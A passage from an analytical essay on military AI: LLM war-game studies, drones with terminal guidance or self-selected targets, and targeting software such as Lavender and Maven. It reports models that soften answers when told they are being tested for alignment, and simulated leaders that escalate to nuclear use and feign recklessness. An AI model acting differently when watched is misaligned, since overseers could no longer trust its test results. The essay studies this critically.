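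Rivera and colleagues also scored each nation's behaviour, giving −2 points for a peaceful action, 4 for military posturing and up to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without any conflict. But the scale makes positive scores likely, because one act of posturing cancels out two peaceful actions. Most of the rises between the start and end of the games were not statistically significant. The sudden jumps within single games are more worrying, because the researchers found no reliable way to predict them.

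*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with three versions of ChatGPT in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models did not lean consistently towards either force or restraint. They were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick out targets.

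The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. The imaginary advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. Such a model could badly mislead a government that used it to predict how a particular group of leaders would behave.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

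| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no deadline, but used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, which caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.

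Payne's rules, however, reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Some of the aggression may therefore be competent play rather than a general tendency to choose nuclear war. No people played the game for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

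Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models single questions and found much less nuclear use. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatening to use them 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

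The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns, so even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would result in nuclear use in nearly half of all games. The remaining gap may come from the models, the rules or the presence of an opponent.

### What prompted games can show about real command

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found inconsistent advice when five models answered in their own words, so multiple-choice questions are not the only cause. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM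 to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Telling models that they are being tested can also change their answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the likely casualties, costs and chances of success. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop for every model. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. A reassuring result from an obvious safety test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

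These games are useful for disproving general assurances. If a model launches a nuclear strike in even one game, its safety training does not rule out recommending one, and five conflicting answers to the same question are a reason not to rely on any one of them. The games do not show how likely a model would be to recommend a strike in a real crisis, because the results change with the rules, the wording and the version of the model.

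These experiments are even further from showing what a government would do. A real leader would also hear from advisers, allies and intelligence agencies. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model influences the options and assessments that reach those humans. None of the experiments measured how a model's advice changes officials' decisions.

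### The fear of fast accidental escalation

Suppose two hostile fleets patrol the same strait with armed drones that return fire automatically. A drone from one fleet mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. The other fleet's drones detect a real attack and shoot back, and the first fleet's drones treat that as an attack too. An officer might need a minute to understand the first alert, and if each exchange takes ten seconds, there will be six exchanges in that time. People on both sides may then be dead, even though every drone after the first followed its rules correctly.

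Payne cites two versions of this fear. Paul Scharre warns that algorithms may act faster than people can deliberate. James Johnson argues that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. Testing one side's system alone would not remove the danger, because events depend on how that system interacts with an enemy system its designers have never seen.

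One reply is that automatic fire need not mean automatic retaliation. A gun such as Phalanx destroys an incoming missile without attacking the ship that launched it, so a state can automate interception and leave counter-attacks to people. Another is that losing a drone kills nobody, so a government can more easily let the incident pass. Automation might even deter attacks. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because such systems reduce human control, though Payne finds this troubling for stability in a crisis.

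Accidents also happen without autonomous weapons, and they do not always escalate. Neither Iraq's attack on the USS Stark nor the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner started a war between the countries involved. These cases offer some reassurance that political leaders can avoid escalation when they have hours or days to find out what happened, but much less reassurance about systems that might fire again within seconds.

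In the second half of the war game that Lamparth and colleagues ran, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Among the human teams that had acted with restraint in the first half, 65 per cent then took actions that the researchers classed as aggressive, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the language models. China's behaviour after the accident affected the human experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect.

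The rules of Payne's games made accidents frequent, and a player could not tell whether an opponent's escalation had been deliberate. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the other side believe they were reckless. These results support the worry that accidents are easy to misread, but players in both games had as long as they needed to respond, so neither game tested the effect of speed.

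The argument that automated weapons could cause fast accidental escalation therefore still depends mainly on reasoning about how the systems would interact. That reasoning is strong when both sides let machines attack launchers, ships or aircraft in response to an apparent attack, but weak when machines may only intercept incoming missiles and a person must order anything more.

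## Weapons that find their own targets in combat

War exposes weapons to conditions that tests and simulations leave out, but armies rarely publish what their weapons' software did in a particular attack. Good evidence shows that many drones can follow a target that a person has chosen, even after losing contact with that person. The evidence is much weaker for drones that search an area and choose a target themselves. News reports often call both kinds "AI drones".

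### What happens when the radio link fails

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera. The link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because the drone descends behind hills and buildings and because soldiers place jammers beside anything worth attacking. Terminal guidance takes over from the pilot for this last stretch. A simple version works like this:

1. The pilot sees a lorry on the screen, places a box around it and locks on.
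2. The software stores the part of the picture inside the box.
3. In each new frame, the software looks near the lorry's last position for the closest match, and updates the stored picture as the lorry grows larger.
4. The software measures how far the lorry is from the drone's line of flight and steers to close the gap.
5. A jammer cuts the link. Steps 3 and 4 need only the camera and the onboard computer, so the drone carries on.

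Russia's Molniya is a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background but does not classify it, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus. All mass-produced versions have this tracking function. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a type of loitering munition. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, while a Lancet costs around $50,000.

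With terminal guidance, the human decision is slightly out of date when the drone strikes. A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second needs 20 seconds to arrive. In that time, the lorry may pass behind another vehicle and the software may start following the wrong one. The driver may get out and surrender, but nobody can call off the attack because the link is gone.

Jamming does not always force an army to accept this. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable's weight reduces the explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. Defenders also have to adapt to guidance that jamming may no longer stop, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped") discusses dummy targets as a defence.

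### Searching for a class of target

A drone that searches for its own targets takes off before anyone has selected one. Its crew loads a route, a search area and a model trained to recognise objects such as rocket launchers. When the drone reaches the area, its software selects an object that the model scores highly enough and follows it much as terminal guidance would. The American directive would class the drone as autonomous because software, not a person, chose the target.

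A searching weapon also has many more chances to misidentify a target than one with only terminal guidance, which mainly endangers whatever is close to the chosen target. A drone that scans a strip 200 metres wide at 25 metres a second covers 3 square kilometres in ten minutes, and it could mistake any vehicle there for a target. The problem of picking out one missile launcher among 199 lorries and buses therefore applies to searching weapons but hardly at all to terminal guidance.

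### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In spring 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-backed government drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli with Turkish help. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

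Many journalists took this as the first known case of a machine hunting people on its own, though Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) added that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died.

The Panel's words support a much weaker claim. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft carried out any given attack. A weapon that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one, and the operator may have chosen the target before losing the link. The Panel's account of the offensive gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike, and the annex it cites on the drone is only an infographic. The Panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media.

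Some retellings added deaths that the Panel had not reported. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article from The Verge saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons. The Panel used that phrase about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

The Panel also had limited means of finding out who had chosen the targets. It complained that Turkey had not answered its questions about arms shipments in detail. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the investigators worked mostly from a distance, and that without intercepting the drones' radio signals they could hardly have established that no operator was involved.

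Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time, according to EurAsian Times. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources as saying that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times but had been autonomous only on the way to the target area.

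These denials are not strong evidence either, because Turkey had broken the embargo by supplying the drones and STM wanted to export them. Güleryüz said the technology was "not there yet", but the Turkish official İsmail Demir said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability if it wished. STM now advertises a swarm system in which each drone can make its own decisions. The advertising and the denials can both be true, because the advertising is about what drones can do, while the denials are about how soldiers used them in 2020.

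The Panel and the Turkish sources agree that Kargu-2s were in Libya, so their presence is well established, but nobody has shown that one chose its own target. The Panel also listed a Harpy, identified in April 2020, among the arms that had reached the government's side. If that identification is correct, a weapon that selects its own targets was also in Libya, though it attacks radars rather than people.

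### Hit rates in Ukraine and Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine uses AI for particular tasks, such as recognising targets, following them and navigating, rather than to run whole missions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

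A gain of that size is plausible where jamming is heavy. Suppose jammers cut the link in 80 per cent of attacks, and pilots hit the target in 80 per cent of the rest. Without terminal guidance, 16 per cent of attacks succeed. Now suppose the pilot locks on before the link fails in nine out of ten jammed attacks, and the guidance software then hits the target three times out of four. This adds 54 percentage points, bringing the success rate to 70 per cent. If jammers cut the link in only 20 per cent of attacks, the same software raises the success rate from 64 to about 78 per cent.

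The reported figures are therefore better evidence about heavily jammed parts of the front than about drones in general. They also measure whether the drone hit what it was aimed at, not whether the target was lawful. Even so, they show why both armies want the technology. A crew that needs one or two drones to destroy a vehicle, instead of the five to ten it used to need, saves money and spends less time exposed to enemy fire.

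In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could also correct their course after losing the signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

On that account, Spiderweb was semi-autonomous, because people selected the groups. It is uncertain how many drones lost their links and whether software ever chose which aircraft in a group to hit. Airfields were an unusually easy setting, because the aircraft were large, distinctive and parked, with few civilians nearby. Success there is weak evidence that the same software would be safe on a public road.

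### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U drone is the strongest candidate for a weapon that searches for targets with a trained model. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published technical findings on it in June 2025 and stated that it can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run recognition models in flight, and appears to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground. It can fly 40 to 60 kilometres with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms.

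These parts show that the V2U could search for targets, but they don't show that its software does this well or did so in any particular attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says only that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models had been trained effectively. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators could also fly the V2U manually over a mobile connection, using a Ukrainian SIM card. A pilot could therefore have chosen the target in any of the early strikes.

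Later wrecks are better evidence that drones have found their own targets. The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network, according to CSIS's study of Russian drones. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so no pilot could have chosen their targets in flight.

CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then struck. It treats this as a sign that the drones chose the target and made decisions as a group. But the attack came months before the first wrecks without modems were found, so pilots may have redirected the drones. The theory that V2Us recognise one another by wing markings is also an inference from pictures, as CSIS acknowledges.

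In July 2026, the CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* seemed to contradict HUR. It stated that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", although Russia had come closest with the V2U. But the paper also calls the V2U fully autonomous and later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". An earlier CSIS study of Russia had also concluded that the country had "likely fielded a fully autonomous" system.

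Much of this conflict comes from different definitions. CSIS describes genuine autonomy as the ability to take a goal, plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A drone that flies a stored route and attacks the first object resembling a rocket launcher would not meet this definition, but it would still be autonomous under the American directive. The wording of *Defining Autonomy* is still too loose, but HUR can be right about target selection even if nobody has built a drone that plans its whole mission.

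Russia has therefore probably used an autonomous weapon, as the United States defines the term, since at least the autumn of 2025. How often the V2U's software picks the right target matters more for civilians than whether the weapon meets that definition, but that rate is unknown.

### Reports from late 2026

More recent reports suggest the technology is spreading but add little proof that weapons are choosing targets. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a November 2026 report by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, described Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing contact with their operators. Its stronger claim, that some also search for and choose targets, relied on Ukrainian intelligence.

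Headlines can overstate the evidence in the articles below them. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found, struck, already without an operator") quotes a Ukrainian soldier who says that AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it before the pilot has noticed anything. Software that points out targets is useful to a pilot but does not replace one. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. His warning implies that he did not think it was doing so yet.

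There is less evidence from other recent wars. Writing about the war in Iran, Just Security highlights AI that automates or advises on steps before and after the weapon is aimed and fired, which is mostly command software. There appears to be no comparably documented case from Sudan of a drone choosing its own target.

### Why a strike rarely shows who chose the target

A Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in the article Rešlová reprints. If investigators find a burnt-out lorry and pieces of a drone beside a road, at least four sequences of events could explain the scene.

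| How the drone reached the lorry | Radio signal needed in the last seconds | Radio needed on board | Could hit a lorry that arrived after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot steered it all the way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pilot locked on and software finished the attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person chose a fixed point before launch | No | No | Only by chance |
| Software searched and chose the lorry | No | No | Yes |

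Investigators can rule out some of these explanations by combining evidence. If the wreck has no radio and no fibre-optic spool, nobody steered the drone or locked it on in flight. If the lorry also reached the spot after the drone took off, the drone was unlikely to be flying to a fixed aiming point, and software probably chose the target. The lack of a radio and spool does not prove this by itself, because a drone without them can still fly to a building that somebody selected the day before.

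Video of an attack can help show whether software or a person steered the weapon, but experts have to interpret it. The maker of Russia's Lancet credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, and a Lancet operator has described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched one of these strikes told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering. They may well be right, but better software would make human and automated steering harder to tell apart.

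The main kinds of source therefore deserve different degrees of trust.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | Strength as evidence that software chose a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage analysis | Which sensors, computers and radios the drone carried | Shows what was possible, not what happened | Moderate, or strong if the time of launch and the target's movements are known |
| Official statement | Findings from captured weapons or secret intelligence | The government has an interest in the war | Moderate with published technical detail, otherwise weak |
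| Maker's claim | Which features the company says it has built | The company wants sales and fears blame | Weak |
| Press report | What soldiers and officials told a journalist | Often repeats one of the other sources | Weak unless the reporter has independent evidence |

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that examining a weapon's insides will not always reveal what it can do. Even an intact drone may therefore not show whether it can find its own targets. The same camera and computer can support either terminal guidance or a search, depending on the software, and an update can quickly change one into the other.

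The best evidence would be a record of the operator's commands and the software's choices, like the tapes investigators used to reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown. A small drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes. Any copy at the ground station belongs to the army that launched the attack, which has little reason to release it if the target was a civilian.

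## Software that proposes targets to commanders

Software at a headquarters, unlike the computer in a small attack drone, survives the strike, so it can keep a record of what it proposed and who approved it. Armies have used such software in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine but have released few of those records. Most of the public evidence about how officers use it comes from anonymous soldiers, official statements and leaks to journalists.

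### From raw data to a ranked list

A decision-support system gathers reports from many sources. In a hypothetical case, a receiver picks up a military radio signal in a valley, a drone photographs a covered lorry there, and an old intelligence file places a missile unit nearby. The software compares the times and positions of the three reports, treats them as describing one object and labels it a probable missile launcher. It then ranks the object against other candidates according to priorities the commander's staff have set. Some systems also suggest a weapon and a unit to fire it. An officer can approve the target, reject it or ask for more evidence.

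Combining reports is useful, but it can make weak evidence look strong. If an analyst identifies a lorry in a drone photograph as a launcher only because an old file lists it as one, software that combines the analyst's report with the file counts the file twice.

Developers of software that rates people collect data on those whom intelligence officers already consider fighters, and a model scores everyone else by how closely they match. Suppose frequent calls to known fighters add 35 points, regular visits to a building they use add 25, and frequent changes of phone add 20. Someone who meets all three criteria scores 80, and the army lists everyone above 75. A rescue worker who phones local officials, visits damaged buildings and often replaces broken phones could get the same score.

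Lowering the threshold adds names that are more likely to be wrong than those already on the list. Suppose a strict threshold lists 10,000 people, 400 of them wrongly, and a looser one lists 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. The error rate is 10 per cent for the longer list as a whole but 16 per cent for the added names.

People pick the past cases, set the threshold, approve a name and authorise a strike at a particular place and time. When an army says a human approved a target, it could mean any of the last three.

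### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used several such tools in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four, including Gospel, which lists buildings to attack, and Lavender, which rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. Another, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts the army when someone Lavender has marked returns home.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham, is the main source on how officers used these ratings. In a passage that iSideWith reprints, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war said that the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Its data included some civil defence workers.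 The army reportedly checked several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 per cent were correct and let officers adopt the lists.

Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which draws on the Guardian, reports that before the war several officers had discussed each target and a legal adviser had approved it. One officer described having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

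If the reported figures of 37,000 people and a 10 per cent error rate are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked for death. If the army checked a sample of 400 names, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people. Not everyone on the list died, and the number on it changed over time. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 people the army attacked from such a list would have been the wrong people.

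Confirming that a target was male would have caught few of these mistakes. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said the main source of error was phones that had passed to someone else. If a fighter gave an old phone to his brother, the voice on it would still be a man's. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that a long time sometimes passed between the alert that a target was at home and the bombing, so even a correctly identified target might have left while his family stayed.

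The army could have spent longer on each review. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,170 hours, which 50 officers could complete in a little over 15 eight-hour days. It is unclear whether they could have found better evidence in ten minutes.

According to The Conversation, the Israeli military denied this account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A database can also produce scores, so the two descriptions of the software are compatible. The disagreement is about what officers did with the scores. Six people with first-hand experience gave specific and unflattering descriptions of their own work, which is fairly strong evidence that officers approved targets rapidly. It is weaker evidence for the exact error rate, because the army has not published the sample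 or said what counted as a mistake.

Later assessments have not settled those details. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. But it warned that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

### How much of the harm came from software

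+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, described Gospel as able to generate targets almost automatically. Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven at best.

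Much of the evidence in the November investigation concerns orders given by people. In the first five days of the war, the army classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army hit them to put pressure on Hamas through the civilian population. Target files included estimates of how many civilians a strike would kill, and one source said the number allowed in an attack on a senior commander had risen from dozens to hundreds.

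Misidentification alone could not account for the death toll. By 23 November the authorities in Gaza had counted 14,800 dead, while the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 fighters. If both figures are roughly right, at least about four in five of the dead were not fighters. If 10 per cent of the people on a target list were misidentified, that would explain only a small part of those deaths. Most of the others must have resulted from decisions about which buildings to bomb and how many bystanders to kill, although software that supplied targets faster let the army apply those decisions more often.

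### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The technology company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven also finds the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes a route and munitions. Commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this work, according to the Arms Control Association.

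In late 2024, Maven's developers added Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Pentagon has since barred Claude in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. With the combined system, officers could request a list of targets, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Military Times reported that it also drafted legal justifications for strikes. These drafts save time, but a reviewer who starts with an argument for attacking may be less likely to look for reasons not to.

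On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a permanent program with its own budget line, by the end of September. When he gave the order, Maven had been in use in a major war for more than a week. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. According to Feinberg's memo, as reported by Bloomberg (2026), the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for performance.

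The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. American forces used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, and they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long officers had to review each one, because planners could have prepared many targets beforehand and teams could have worked in parallel. The totals explain why people worry about hurried approval, but unlike the Israeli officers' testimony, they do not show that it happened.

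### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other counts exceed 170. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base.

Officers at US Central Command used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the target coordinates for the strike that hit a school in Iran, according to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely, according to the same report, reprinted in Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains how a reviewer could miss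 the school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare them with older images to notice the changes.

Later reports described other missed chances to prevent the strike. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets did not see the note because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

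In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the mission's report. If the mission was right, the missile hit the building its users had aimed at, so the failure was in choosing the target, not in guidance.

The public evidence therefore traces the strike to old data that people did not check, and does not show that any software malfunctioned. The role of AI is less settled than the first reports suggested, because the Arms Control Association says the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, and O'Connor notes that media reports have since cited over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation in late November. Maven's logs could show whether the software proposed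 the school, who reviewed it and what they looked at.

Lawfare emphasises that even software that works perfectly can multiply the effect of bad data. If one entry in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and nobody checks, 1,300 strikes would hit about one such building and 13,000 would hit about 13. The error rate would be the same, but the faster campaign would kill more people before anyone could find and correct the fault.

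### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. According to CSIS, it now combines reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians, who send sightings through a chatbot. It also carries live video with AI analysis, helps units tell friend from foe and keeps their drones out of one another's way.

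Delta has a broader purpose than Maven, which CSIS says was built for intelligence and targeting. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone, and a mission with one small attack drone can involve three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Delta gives these people a shared view of the battlefield. The AI analysis may flag a vehicle, but CSIS does not describe Delta as making the decision for the commander.

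Delta is good evidence that soldiers find such software useful, since it grew from their requests. It is much weaker evidence that targeting software makes attacks more accurate, because CSIS gives no error rate for Delta's AI analysis and no comparison of civilian harm with and without it. Civilian reports also need checking, because a frightened witness can mistake a lorry for a launcher and an enemy can send false sightings. Russia is building an equivalent of Delta called Svod.

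### The case for better software

The best argument for these systems is that they could prevent accidents caused by missing information. Shared data on friendly flights might have kept a Patriot crew from shooting down a British Tornado in 2003. In Minab, software could have compared old and new satellite images, found the analyst's note, or blocked a target whose file was several years old.

Speed can also protect civilians if staff use the time they save to check targets. Suppose a team has eight hours to review 40 targets, or 12 minutes for each. If gathering data takes nine of those minutes, three are left for judgement. Software that cuts the gathering to one minute would leave 11. But if commanders then ask for 160 targets, the team has only three minutes for each, including two for judgement. The officers in Arab News's account said their superiors constantly pressed them for more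 targets.

More targets may not bring victory closer. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with military success.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues in the same article that whether anyone checks the results matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. He is criticizing what armies buy, not the technology. Headquarters software could record every target it proposed, the evidence an officer opened and how long approval took. Such records would be much better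 than a crew's memory, provided someone outside the chain of command could read them.

### When an approval is a decision

Approving a target is a real decision only if the officer could have found a reason to refuse. That requires evidence besides the software's score, time to read it, and permission to say no. Twenty seconds might be enough if another analyst had already spent a day on the case. According to the Israeli officers, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had flagged a name, so many of their approvals were decisions only in form. Under such conditions, mistakes would get through even without automation bias.

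The share of proposals that officers reject is a rough test of how well they catch mistakes. If 10 per cent of the proposed names are wrong and officers reject 1 per cent of all the names, they catch at most one mistake in ten. An army that did not know the true error rate could add 100 names it knew to be wrong, with safeguards against any attack on them, and count how many the officers rejected.

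CSIS argues that targeting software can itself be an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they do, and software that directs a drone can select a target just as software inside the drone can. It also warns that if the definition covers only the munition, the software that makes the lethal decision could fall outside the rules on testing and accountability.

The argument is convincing for software that can order an attack by itself. But CSIS uses two standards. Its proposed definition requires an agent to select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude Maven as long as officers really approve each target. The paper also says the rules should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include much software that only advises.

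Just Security prefers updating the existing definitions to overhauling them, but agrees that they don't make clear how to classify AI that proposes courses of action. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status could in theory lead the military to target directly from the system instead of passing proposals to people for review, which the official called "a big deal". The Pentagon could regulate advisory software without calling it a weapon, by requiring realistic tests of the whole process, including the officers who approve the targets. Under such a rule, an army that gave a human reviewer 20 seconds to check a target would have to show that the review caught mistakes.

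## Who is responsible when a machine kills

An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds can at least be asked to explain the decision. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody has chosen who dies, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed if the killing was wrong. They call this a responsibility gap.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anything else. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

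1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
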